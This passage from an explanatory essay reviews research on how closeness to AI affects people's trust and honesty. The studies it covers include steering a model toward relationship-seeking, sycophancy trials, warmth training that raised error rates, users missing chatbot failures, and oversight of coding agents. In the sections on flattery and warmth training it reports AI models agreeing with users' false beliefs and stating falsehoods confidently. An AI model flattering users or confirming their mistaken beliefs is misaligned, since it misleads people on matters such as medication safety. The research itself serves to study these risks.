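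The researchers controlled this inclination by changing the model's internal activity. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers while it processes it. Kirk and colleagues trained a *steering vector*, another list of numbers, that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour such as joking, expressing simulated emotion and showing interest in the user. They then added a multiple of this vector to the model's internal numbers:

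*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

Here *h* is the model's original internal state, *v* is the steering vector and λ is the dose. At λ = 0, the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1, it is at its most relationship-seeking, and at λ = −1, it is cold and formal. With this method, the researchers could vary the dose in small steps, and participants couldn't easily override the steering by telling the model to behave differently.

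The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking version (λ above 0) with those who had a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0). All ratings are on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Liking the AI | +5.4 |
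| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

None of these results shows whether people noticed the AI's errors or whether their trust matched its accuracy. The questions about reliance come closest, as they covered whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. But someone might do all of these things because the advice was good.

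People relied slightly more on relationship-seeking AI but did not find it more helpful. The contrast was larger between topics, where people who discussed personal matters relied on the AI 8.6 points more than those who discussed politics, but rated it 4.3 points less helpful. The gap in reliance grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. These results suggest that people may have come to rely on the AI for reasons other than its usefulness. However, personal conversations provide more problems to discuss and more advice to act on than policy debates, so some of the reliance gap between topics would exist even if people judged the AI perfectly.

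Across all versions, sadness at the end of conversations rose by 1.9 points a week, while the feeling of being understood fell by 1.7. The relationship-seeking AI was 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one at first, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. People can become more attached to an AI while finding its company less rewarding. If attachment does affect how they judge its answers, researchers who only ask how much they enjoy using it could miss the effect.

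Attachment might also affect how well people understand AI. After a month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions believed somewhat more strongly, by 4.9 points, that AI systems are conscious. A single conversation had no significant effect a month later. If today's AI systems are not conscious, emotional closeness made people understand them less well, but the trial did not examine whether believing that AI is conscious affected how people handled wrong answers.

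### Three weeks of flattery

An AI can also make people feel close to it by agreeing with them, a habit researchers call *sycophancy*. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal topics with it every other day for three weeks.

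The flattering AI made people feel more understood than the neutral one did, and this feeling grew with use. People also reported stronger intentions to act on the flattering AI's advice. But they were not significantly more certain of their views, and they scored about the same on intellectual humility.

Stronger intentions to act could be a sign of over-reliance, or they could arise because people need little persuading to take advice that agrees with what they already wanted to do. The trial had no standard for judging which advice people should have rejected. Its main outcomes concerned relationships. People who talked to the flattering AI were less satisfied with their social interactions than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7).

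In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three styles and choose one to keep talking to. Just over half (54.6%) chose the flattering AI. Their reasons were more often that it understood them best or made conversation easiest, whereas people who picked the challenging AI more often valued its advice as the most objective. Some people may therefore enjoy flattery without mistaking it for accuracy, at least when they have just compared it with other styles, which most users of a companion app have not done.

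### People who already have AI companions

Attachment to one AI may influence how people see another. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of AI companions, then had 110 of them talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, the participants saw the chatbot differently from their own companion, but from the third week their perceptions of the two became more alike.

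This could harm trust calibration if it extends to judgments of accuracy. The widower might trust a new chatbot's medical answers because he trusts his companion, even if the two systems have very different error rates. That would be poor specificity, similar to the drone supervisors' failure to single out the faulty drone. But Hwang and colleagues studied perceptions and attachment, not how well people judged the chatbot's answers. People who had already bonded with one AI may also just be inclined to see others in a similar way.

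Studies of companion users sometimes use "overreliance" in a different, emotional sense. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations that 110 adults donated from the companion services Character.AI and Replika. Behaviours related to emotional overreliance appeared in 63.2% of conversations, and observable harm in 10.5%. The overreliance behaviours were intermittent, appearing in 9.8% of the users' messages.

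Reliance on an AI for comfort can't be checked against a right answer, so the researchers look for reliance that becomes compulsive, crowds out other relationships or reduces a person's autonomy. The widower could rely on his app in this way even if every fact it gave him were correct.

In the conversations, some users showed less confidence in their own judgement, which could make them less willing to reject bad advice. However, Nguyen and colleagues did not compare these users' responses to factual errors with those of other users.

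Other long studies measured wellbeing or social life. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano had 183 people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, they found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered again about a year later, and linked sustained companionship to lower wellbeing. Neither result shows whether these people were better or worse than others at judging an AI's answers.

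### Training for warmth can add errors

Companion apps may also make more errors for their users to spot. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), three of the researchers from the flattery trial, tested how warmth affects the models themselves. They rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in warmer language, aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

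The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks, and training for warmth raised them by 7.4 percentage points on average. The paper's summary gives a larger increase, of 10 to 30 points, but the 7.4-point average is a better guide to the effect on ordinary questions.

The gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 percentage points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Expressions of closeness to the model did not significantly change the gap, but a lonely or grieving user who expresses closeness may well express sadness too.

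Two checks suggest that warmth caused the errors. The researchers trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style, and these models did about as well as the originals or better. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not simply made them less capable overall.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, found that written instructions to be warm also increased errors in two models, but the increases were smaller and less consistent than those from training.

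The results show that warmth can reduce accuracy, but they don't provide an error rate for current companion apps, because all five models date from 2024 and companies may use other methods to make their products friendly.

These results also complicate the month-long trial. Kirk and colleagues steered a version of a model that became less accurate when Ibrahim and colleagues trained it for warmth. Kirk's team confirmed that its language remained coherent, but a coherent answer can still be wrong. Participants with the relationship-seeking versions may have received more errors, though we can't tell without a test of accuracy. If they did, rating these versions as equally helpful would be a sign of poor judgement.

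Errors that confirm a user's belief are especially hard to notice. If the widower wrongly thinks he can drink wine with his painkillers and the app agrees, the answer won't surprise him. This can happen without attachment, because anyone is less likely to question an answer they already believe.

Warmth could therefore increase the number of errors and reduce the share that people notice. Suppose a model gives 20 wrong answers out of 100, and the user notices 10 and misses 10. If warmth raises the number of wrong answers to 27 and lowers the share noticed from 50% to 40%, the user notices about 11 and misses about 16. The user would see almost no change, although the number of unnoticed errors has risen by more than half.

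### How warmth might help

Warmth could also help people use an AI better, for instance by making them more willing to reveal a mistake or ask a sensitive question. One health worker in Rajasthan told Wadhwa and colleagues that she had stopped asking her supervisor about her mistakes after he scolded her in front of 15 colleagues. She thought she would learn faster from a chatbot like the friend bot. Other workers said they would feel free to ask it about menstruation or family planning.

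An AI can only help with a problem that someone mentions, and workers might consult the Health Department bot less often than the friend bot. This is a reason not to replace the friend bot. But the workers were reacting to mock-ups, and the researchers did not measure whether they asked the friend bot more questions or learned more from its answers.

Warmth might also stop people from giving up on a useful system too soon. Yazan and colleagues cite a finding that people were more forgiving of errors by chatbots that seemed more human. This fits the prediction from relationship equity, and such forgiveness would improve calibration if people otherwise trusted the system less than it deserved.

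The evidence that attachment makes people more willing to correct an AI is weaker. De Visser and colleagues predicted that goodwill would help teammates point out each other's errors, but the month-long trial and the flattery trial do not report how often people corrected the AI. Participants who had the relationship-seeking AI said they felt 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal information. This could give an AI more information to use, but people did not find its help any better.

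The best experimental argument for warmth is that it may reduce under-reliance. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, half the chatbot's answers were wrong, but if a chatbot is usually right, agreeing with it more readily can improve decisions.

Suppose a neutral chatbot is right in 90 of 100 cases, and its user accepts 70% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The table applies Yazan and colleagues' estimates for a warm style to this user, first with the same answers and then with 7.4 more errors, the average increase caused by warmth training. As in the example of users A and B, the user finds the right answer after rejecting a wrong one and ends up wrong after rejecting a right one.

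| Chatbot | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63 | 5 | 68 |
| Warm style, same answers | 74 | 7 | 77 |
| Warm style, more errors | 68 | 12 | 73 |

The person makes more correct decisions with either warm chatbot than with the neutral one. This result depends on the person initially rejecting many right answers, and on estimates with wide margins of error. It also counts all mistakes as equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the warm chatbot with more errors is worse than the neutral one. The warm chatbot that gives the same answers as the neutral one remains better until the ratio reaches about six. The warm chatbot with more errors might therefore be better than the neutral one for a pub quiz but worse for questions about painkillers and wine.

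## Whether people admit what they and the AI get wrong

People can be honest about an AI in one setting and not in another. The widower might know that his companion app gets dates wrong, yet tell the app it is doing well and never mention the mistakes to his daughter. The honesty part of the claim about closeness therefore covers what people admit to themselves, to the AI and to other people.

The evidence is strongest on what people admit to themselves. In experiments, people who can consult an AI almost stop saying they don't know, and they overestimate how well they did. A few older experiments found that people rate a computer more kindly when that computer collects the rating. Customers also seem less willing to tell others about an AI's failure than about a human employee's. Few of these studies compare close users with distant ones, so most show pressures on honesty that affect all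 users, close or not.

### Saying "I don't know"

Before people answer a question, they have to judge whether they know enough, and psychologists call this kind of judgement about one's own knowledge *metacognition*. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to an AI changes this judgement. They ran five online experiments with 3,132 people in total, asking each person six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some could also ask an AI.

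The researchers picked details that rarely appear in online text, and they used a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of them wrong. If the AI had been reliable, people might have said "I don't know" less often only because they were learning the answers.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people with AI declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with answers the model had produced earlier, and the figures were 44% and 3%.

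The other three experiments added money for half of the participants, who earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The percentages in the table are shares of all six questions.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, confidence rated after each answer | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
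| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, no confidence ratings | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions and got fewer of them right, so the wrong advice must have replaced some right answers they would otherwise have given. The effect was just as large when the AI's answer appeared without people asking for it, as it does at the top of many search results.

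In the experiment that measured confidence, people without AI or money rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average, close to the 28% of questions they got right. People with AI rated theirs at 76 but got 10% right. The ratings were not explicit estimates of the chance of being right, but the 66-point gap is too large to explain by how people used the scale.

Money made people more careful with the AI. They asked for its advice less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in one experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the next), and they got more answers right when they had it. But money did not significantly reduce the AI's effect on how often people declined. Where money made people decline more often, the increase was about as large with AI as without.

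People who had AI lost money by being too confident. Under these rules, a person should answer only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment without confidence ratings, people with AI and money at stake got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, for an average loss of 36 cents over the six questions. People without AI lost about 3 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

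Deferring to the AI could have been sensible delegation, because participants had no way of knowing that its advice was usually wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues go too far in citing those wrong answers to rule this out. Other models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Someone whose own chatbot is good at film trivia could reasonably have trusted this one, and could have been sincere in claiming to know the answer. The experiments show that people became unaware of their ignorance, not that they hid it.

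The measure of declining is also rather strict. The researchers counted a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer, so they would have missed people who became more hesitant but still answered. How often people declined also depended on the set-up, and was lowest in the experiment with confidence ratings, perhaps because having to rate an answer encouraged people to give one. However, the AI's effect appeared in all five experiments, so these details affect its size more than its direction.

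Access to an AI isn't closeness in any of the four senses. Participants used the AI for a few minutes, and the researchers did not compare new users with experienced ones. Long experience might keep people saying "I don't know" if they have caught chatbots inventing visual details, or lead them to give up saying it even sooner if they have had a hundred good answers about films.

### Accepting an answer without much thought

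In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's output with little scrutiny. Their three experiments gave 1,372 people an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a classic puzzle of this type, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and people have to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts. Many people think of 100 minutes, but the answer is five minutes.

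In *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*, Orland describes an experiment in which researchers secretly varied whether the AI gave right or wrong answers. Participants accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7%. Marcoccia and colleagues report that people who consulted an AI that was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and that neither incentives nor time pressure removed this pattern.

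A person can check the answer to a puzzle like this by working it out, unlike the answer to a question about a film. The participants could have found the AI's error using only the question, so a lack of knowledge explains less of their behaviour.

Surrender was more common among Shaw and Nave's participants with higher trust in AI. It was less common among those with a high need for cognition (a taste for effortful thinking) and those with high fluid intelligence (the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems). The link with trust is a reason to be wary of any closeness that raises trust without adding information. But it is only a correlation, and people who trust AI more may differ in other ways, such as how much they enjoy puzzles.

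### Judging one's own performance

People can also misjudge their own performance when an AI's help is useful. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logical problems from the LSAT. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population that had worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points.

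The people who do worst on a test usually overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. It appeared in a comparable sample without AI but not in this one, where everyone had the same AI. On average, people in this sample still thought they had done much better than they had, and low scorers were not the only ones who overrated themselves.

The study also provides rare evidence on whether people who understand AI judge themselves more accurately. Participants completed an AI literacy questionnaire, which included their technical knowledge and their ability to appraise AI critically. Those who scored higher on these two parts were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. We would expect the opposite if understanding AI made people more honest with themselves.

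One explanation is that people who know about AI expect to be good at using it, and so assume that the answers they got with it are right. Another is that some people rate themselves generously in general. The literacy questionnaire asks people to describe their own abilities, and someone who rates their knowledge of AI generously may do the same with their test answers. In that case, the study's result reflects general self-confidence, and a test of what people actually know about AI might give a different result.

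How people used the AI may also matter. Aalto University's summary of the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, warns that stopping after a single prompt limits ChatGPT's usefulness more than users realise. A student who asks once sees only one fluent answer. If she rephrased the question and got a conflicting answer, she would know that at least one was wrong.

People may also misjudge how good they are at catching an AI's errors. *The Illusion of Knowing* (Liao, Chuan and colleagues, 2026) studied how 506 people assessed the accuracy of AI-written health information, and found a systematic mismatch between how well they thought they had done and how well they had done. A survey that asks people whether they can tell when a chatbot is wrong therefore measures their confidence. Programmers have similarly misjudged how much time an AI saves them.

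### Rating a computer to its face

A student will probably speak more kindly of a lesson to the teacher who gave it than to a colleague who asks on her behalf. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether people show computers the same courtesy. In the first of two experiments, 30 people did a task with a text-based computer and then rated how well it had performed. Some gave their ratings on the same computer, some on an identical one and some on paper.

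People who answered on the same computer gave it higher ratings, and their ratings varied less from person to person. A second experiment, also with 30 people, found the same with computers that used a voice.

All the groups had worked with the same kind of machine before the questions began, so no group had reason to notice fewer faults than another. The difference most likely arose because some people saw flaws but softened their reports of them. With about ten people in each group, however, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

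Polite ratings could mislead a company that has its chatbot ask users how it is doing. Suppose users would give one version 4 out of 10 and another 8 if a neutral party asked, but 7 and 9 when the chatbot asks. Both versions would look good, and the gap between them would shrink from four points to two. This narrowing is a guess about the effect of politeness, because Nass and colleagues found that ratings varied less from person to person and did not compare better and worse computers.

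*Media Equation Revisited* tested the same idea with an animated character called Max. After talking to Max for ten minutes, 63 people evaluated the character. Max asked some of them the questions, while others filled in a paper questionnaire, either in front of Max or in another room. People rated Max more favorably when Max asked the questions.

Other research casts doubt on how far people treat computers like people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants tried harder to please or appease an interviewer they took to be human than a computer interviewer. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz also challenge the idea that the two kinds of interaction are alike, with an experiment in which people held a structured text conversation.

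These findings can all be true, because the experiments make different comparisons. Nass and colleagues compared a computer that asks about itself with one that asks about another computer. Aharoni and Fridlund compared a computer with a person. Someone might be slightly polite to a computer and much more polite to a person. The widower would then speak more kindly about his app to the app itself than to a researcher, but he would still be franker with the app than with a friend.

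All of these experiments predate today's chatbots, which converse far better and sometimes express affection. That could make people more polite. But people now routinely correct chatbots while using them. A person who types "that's the wrong date" usually gets another attempt, whereas the participants who rated a computer had finished using it and gained nothing by criticising it. People may well correct an AI freely during a task and still praise it when it prompts them for a rating.

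People in the experiments also used the machine only briefly, so the results don't show whether politeness grows with attachment. Health workers accepted wrong advice more often from a friend-like chatbot, but these experiments don't show whether people would also rate such a chatbot more kindly than a neutral one.

### Who gets the blame

Psychologists have found that people tend to take credit for their successes and blame failures on other people or on circumstances, a pattern called *self-serving bias*. Someone with this bias would readily admit the AI's mistakes but be slow to admit their own.

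*Don't Blame the Computer* (Moon, 2003) tested whether a personal history with a computer changes how people assign credit and blame. People generally blamed the computer for bad results and took credit for good ones. But those who had earlier told the computer intimate things about themselves were more willing to credit it and to accept blame. Of the research on blame, this study comes closest to examining emotional attachment, and it suggests that attachment can make people less defensive.

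People can be less defensive and still be wrong about what failed. Suppose someone tells an app about his tastes, and it recommends a film he hates. If he concludes that he must have described himself badly, he isn't being defensive, but he may be excusing a bad recommendation system. To know whether he was right, we would need a record of why the app chose the film.

Later experiments don't consistently find that people blame machines. In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, Jia, Wu and Sundar sent 31 students on a treasure hunt guided by a phone app. Afterwards, the researchers told each student that they had come either first or 68th out of 74 players, regardless of how they had done. The students rated how much they had been in control and how deliberately the app had acted.

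Winning or losing made no significant difference to either rating, although the effect on students' ratings of their own control came close (p = .06). Less sociable students claimed less control after losing, as self-serving bias predicts. But they also tended to see less intention in the app after losing, which is the opposite of blaming it. Among more sociable students, the result mattered less or had the reverse effect. The sample was small, so these patterns may not replicate. The questions were also indirect, since agreeing or disagreeing with "I felt that I had control over the game process" is not quite an admission of fault.

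The type of help might matter. Serenko and Cocosila (2004), in *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users*, had 30 people at a university read four short stories about the animated assistants in Microsoft Office. In two stories the user asked the assistant for help, and in the other two the assistant popped up with a tip. Each kind of help succeeded once and failed once.

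The paper concludes that people blame themselves when their own search for help fails, and blame the assistant when it volunteers a useless tip. The data don't support this conclusion, though it is intuitive. The two comparisons gave *t* values of 1.10 and 0.72, and with 30 people, statistical significance requires a value of about 2.

Half of these participants had been in similar situations. They tended to give the assistant more of the credit for good results and more of the blame for bad ones than the other half did. This weakly suggests that experience leads people to attribute good and bad results alike more to the machine, which would not be self-serving. But the difference was only half a point on the rating scale, and the paper reports no test of whether it could be due to chance.

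*Are interface agents scapegoats?* (2007), a larger experiment with 202 Office users, also found that people don't always blame the assistant for failures and take the credit for successes. But users blamed assistants more for failures when the assistants were more autonomous. If this applies to today's coding agents, a programmer who lets an agent work alone for an hour may be quick to report its errors. A programmer who approved each command may find errors more awkward to report, because admitting that the agent deleted the wrong file also means admitting that she let it.

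### Telling other people

Most people learn about an AI's faults from others, through reviews, complaints and conversations with colleagues. In three experiments, Huang (2021) found that customers were less willing to tell others about a service failure when an AI recommendation system had caused it than when a human employee had. Yet they saw the failure as equally bad, blamed the company as much and were just as dissatisfied.

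If customers do the same outside the laboratory, reviews will make AI services look better than they are. For example, an AI and a human employee might each make 100 bad recommendations, and 30 customers might complain publicly about the employee but only 20 about the AI. Someone who reads the complaints would conclude that the employee is wrong 50% more often.

Customers may keep quiet about a bad recommendation because the system based it on their own past choices, so it feels partly like their own fault or reveals something about them. If so, this kind of closeness to the AI makes people less frank. It is just as possible that they find a story about a rude waiter more worth telling than one about a poor list of films.

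Having chosen the technology gives experienced users another reason to be less than frank. In research on how people adopt new computing products, experienced and innovative users tend to be too optimistic about the product they have adopted. When they hear that it has failed, they are more likely than later adopters to blame other users rather than the product. This may be partly because experienced users know how many failures are due to misuse, but we should still be careful about treating enthusiasts as neutral witnesses.

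Being open about using AI at work can also make people less trusted. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less than people who did not. The disclosure itself reduces trust, even if the AI's work was good.

This penalty can keep errors hidden. Suppose a programmer discovers that a function written by her coding assistant loses customers' orders. To warn her colleagues about the assistant, she has to tell them she used it. If she says only that she found a bug, she avoids the penalty, but her colleagues don't learn to look for similar bugs in other AI-written code.

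An employee may hide her use of AI even if being discovered would be worse than disclosing it. If disclosure would lower her colleagues' trust by 10 units and discovery would lower it by 25, she loses less trust on average by hiding it as long as the chance of discovery is below 40%. People who use AI for most of their work face this choice more often than people who use it once a month. Close users may therefore know more about an AI's faults but also have more to lose by talking about them.

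Schilke and Reimann measured how others react when people disclose that they used AI, so their experiments explain why people might conceal it but don't show how many do. The penalty for disclosing may also shrink as AI becomes a normal part of office work and colleagues assume everyone uses it.

### Why surveys of users can mislead

Surveys seem a direct way to find out whether closer users are franker, because researchers can ask people how often they use AI and what they think of it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, more respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools (46%) than trusted it (33%). The most experienced developers were the most sceptical, and 20% of them said they highly distrusted it.

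The experience in question is experience of programming, so this finding does not support the claim about closeness to AI. A developer with 20 years in the job may have started using AI last spring. Her scepticism fits Bainbridge's suggestion that people who once did a task by hand are better placed to supervise the machine that takes it over. It does not show that long use of an AI makes people sceptical, and in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues on warm chatbots, more frequent users of chatbots trusted them more.

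Even a survey that measured AI use properly would be hard to interpret, because people choose how much to use it. Suppose 100 people try a coding assistant. It fails on 10% of tasks for 50 of them, and on 40% for the other 50, whose work is more unusual. If most of the second group stop using it, the remaining frequent users will mostly report few faults. They would be right about their own work, but compared with the people who gave up, they would seem to have stopped noticing the assistant's errors.

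Frequent use can also make people seem more observant than they are. Suppose everyone notices an error in 5% of the answers they get. Someone who has asked five questions has a 23% chance of having noticed at least one error, while someone who has asked 100 has a chance above 99%. Frequent users would therefore be far more likely to answer yes to the survey question "Have you ever seen an AI make a mistake?", even though they are no better at spotting mistakes.

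Frankness and use may also share a cause. Employees at a company with a relaxed attitude to AI may use it every day and talk openly about its errors, while employees at a stricter company do neither. Comparing employees at both companies would show that frequent users are franker, but making someone at the stricter company use AI more would not necessarily make them franker. The penalty for disclosure also distorts the comparison, because people who hide their AI use from colleagues may hide it from a survey too, and so be counted as infrequent users.

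Researchers could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning people to use an AI heavily or lightly for several months, recording its errors, and then asking both groups what share of its answers were wrong. They would need to ask for a share rather than a count so that heavy users did not score higher just because they had seen more errors. They would also need to ask anonymously and away from the AI, to reduce fear of a penalty and any politeness towards the machine.

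## Records of real use of chatbots and coding agents

Without an experiment that assigns people to heavy or light AI use for months, the best evidence on long-term use comes from records of what people do. In these records, skilled users object to more of a chatbot's errors. Experienced users of a coding agent let it run with fewer approvals but interrupt it more often. Both patterns could mean that people learn where an AI fails. But the records mostly show how users reacted, so errors that nobody reacted to are easy to miss.

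### Failures that users don't mention

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, estimated how often people react when a chatbot lets them down. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, whose users got free access and in return let researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. From this collection, they took a random sample of 100,000 English conversations from 2023 and 2024, and sorted the failures into three groups:

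- *Visible*: the user reacted, for example by correcting the AI, complaining or repeating the request.
- *Invisible*: something went wrong, but the user gave no sign of it.
- *Mixed*: the user reacted to some problems but not to others.

One study found a failure in 63% of conversations. Of these failures, 79% were invisible, 12% visible and 9% mixed. In one common type, the *confidence trap*, the AI states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it. In another, the *silent mismatch*, the AI gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask.

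The 79% is a poor estimate of the share of errors that people miss, because "invisible" here means only that someone reading the conversation can't see a reaction. The user may still have noticed the error. In the most common type of invisible failure, the *walkaway*, the user leaves without getting what they wanted. Someone who asks for a nut-free recipe, sees almonds in the ingredients and closes the window has noticed the failure, but the record looks the same as if she had accepted the recipe. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which to object. Among longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%.

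Language models did the rating. Three of them first tagged each conversation with signals, such as a factual error or a frustrated user. Claude Opus 4.6 then classified the failures from a list of these signals, without reading the conversation. When GPT-5.4 did the same for 10,000 conversations, the two models agreed 94% of the time. But both used the same signals, so their agreement doesn't show that the signals were correct. Agreement on whether a conversation contained a factual error was only moderate (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

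Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single messages to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the new ones, which is good evidence that the models improved. Most of the remaining failures were invisible, but that is not evidence about users, who never saw the new answers and so could not object to them.

### Whether fluent users see more failures or cause more

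In a second study, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) asked how a user's skill with AI relates to these failures. They sampled 1,000 WildChat conversations from each of the 27 months from May 2023 to July 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each conversation and rated the user's fluency as minimal, low, moderate or high. It looked for 17 fluent behaviours, such as refining a request over several attempts, and seven opposite ones, such as passively accepting the AI's output. It also rated the complexity of the task from 1 to 5. The researchers assessed failures using the same method as before.

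The main analysis covers 20,969 conversations. It excludes two unusual groups, one that used a popular template for writing image prompts and another that seems to have come from an automated chat participant in an online game.

| | Minimal fluency | High fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Average task complexity (1 to 5) | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of these failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |
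| Share that were invisible | 86% | 22% |
| Share that were mixed (the remainder) | 2% | 19% |

Fluent users' conversations were more than twice as likely to contain failures, and harder tasks are an obvious reason. Potts and Sudhof tested this with a statistical model that compares conversations of similar complexity and length and allows for differences between subjects. Each extra point of complexity lowered the odds of a failure-free conversation by about 40%, so the 1.6-point gap between the two groups would lower them by more than half. Going from minimal to high fluency raised the odds by about 40%, which isn't enough to make up for the harder tasks. Fluent users therefore seem to do slightly better than others on similar tasks but run into more failures because they attempt harder ones.

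More fluent users also react to a larger share of those failures. In a second model, each step up in fluency doubled the odds that a failure was visible, so the odds were about eight times as high at high fluency as at minimal fluency. Harder tasks can't explain this, because greater complexity made failures less likely to be visible.

Fluent users meet more failures and react to a larger share of them, but they also miss more. A fluent user may correct three errors in a spreadsheet formula and still miss a fourth. Counting the mixed conversations, about 26 in 100 conversations with highly fluent users contained a failure that the user didn't react to, compared with about 21 in 100 with minimally fluent users.

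The link between fluency and visible failures is also partly circular, because the model rated fluency from the conversation in which the failure happened. A user who questions a wrong answer looks fluent and makes the failure visible in the same message, while a user who accepts it looks passive and the failure counts as invisible. The two ratings would therefore correlate to some extent even if no user had any lasting skill. A better test would rate fluency in one conversation and count visible failures in the same person's next ten.

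Complaints can also raise the number of failures on record. If a user points out that a chatbot gave the wrong year for a film, the rating models have a clear sign of a failure, which they would otherwise have to detect themselves. Some of the extra failures recorded for fluent users may be errors that the models would have missed if the user hadn't complained.

Potts and Sudhof write about what happens as users gain experience, but they rated separate conversations and didn't follow anyone over time. A newcomer can be fluent, and someone who has used a chatbot for two years can still accept everything it writes, so the study is more relevant to involvement in each step than to long experience. It suggests that people who work through a task with an AI respond to more of its errors, although the circular ratings probably exaggerate the difference.

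Both studies also found that the subject matters. In the first, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. A programmer can run the code and see it fail, but someone who asks for a summary of a historical debate gets no error message.

### More autonomy and more interruptions

Coding agents leave more detailed records than chatbots do, and these records show when a user approves an action or stops the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used them to compare newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch to full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

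More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A *turn* is the work an agent does between a user's message and the point where it stops.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps because they have learned when to intervene. If this is right, experience helps people focus their oversight where it is needed, and programmers who stop reading every command aren't being complacent.

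The same figures could arise without any gain in skill. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while a user who has turned approvals off can only interrupt. Suppose each turn in a manually approved session includes five permission requests, and users reject 3% of them, the rate Anthropic later reported. About 14% of those turns would then include a rejection. Suppose also that 80% of new users' turns and 60% of experienced users' turns need manual approval, and that rejections and interruptions never fall in the same turn. New users would then step in during about 16% of all turns and experienced users during about 17%, with experienced users interrupting more and rejecting less.

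Many interruptions are also not responses to errors. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users had enough help to continue alone. An experienced programmer may interrupt more often because she recognises a mistake, or because she sees sooner that she can finish the job herself.

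Automatic approval is off by default, so people have to discover it before they can choose it. In the records, someone who would have used it on the first day but only discovered it in the third week looks like someone whose trust has grown. Anthropic acknowledges that the default probably accounts for part of the change.

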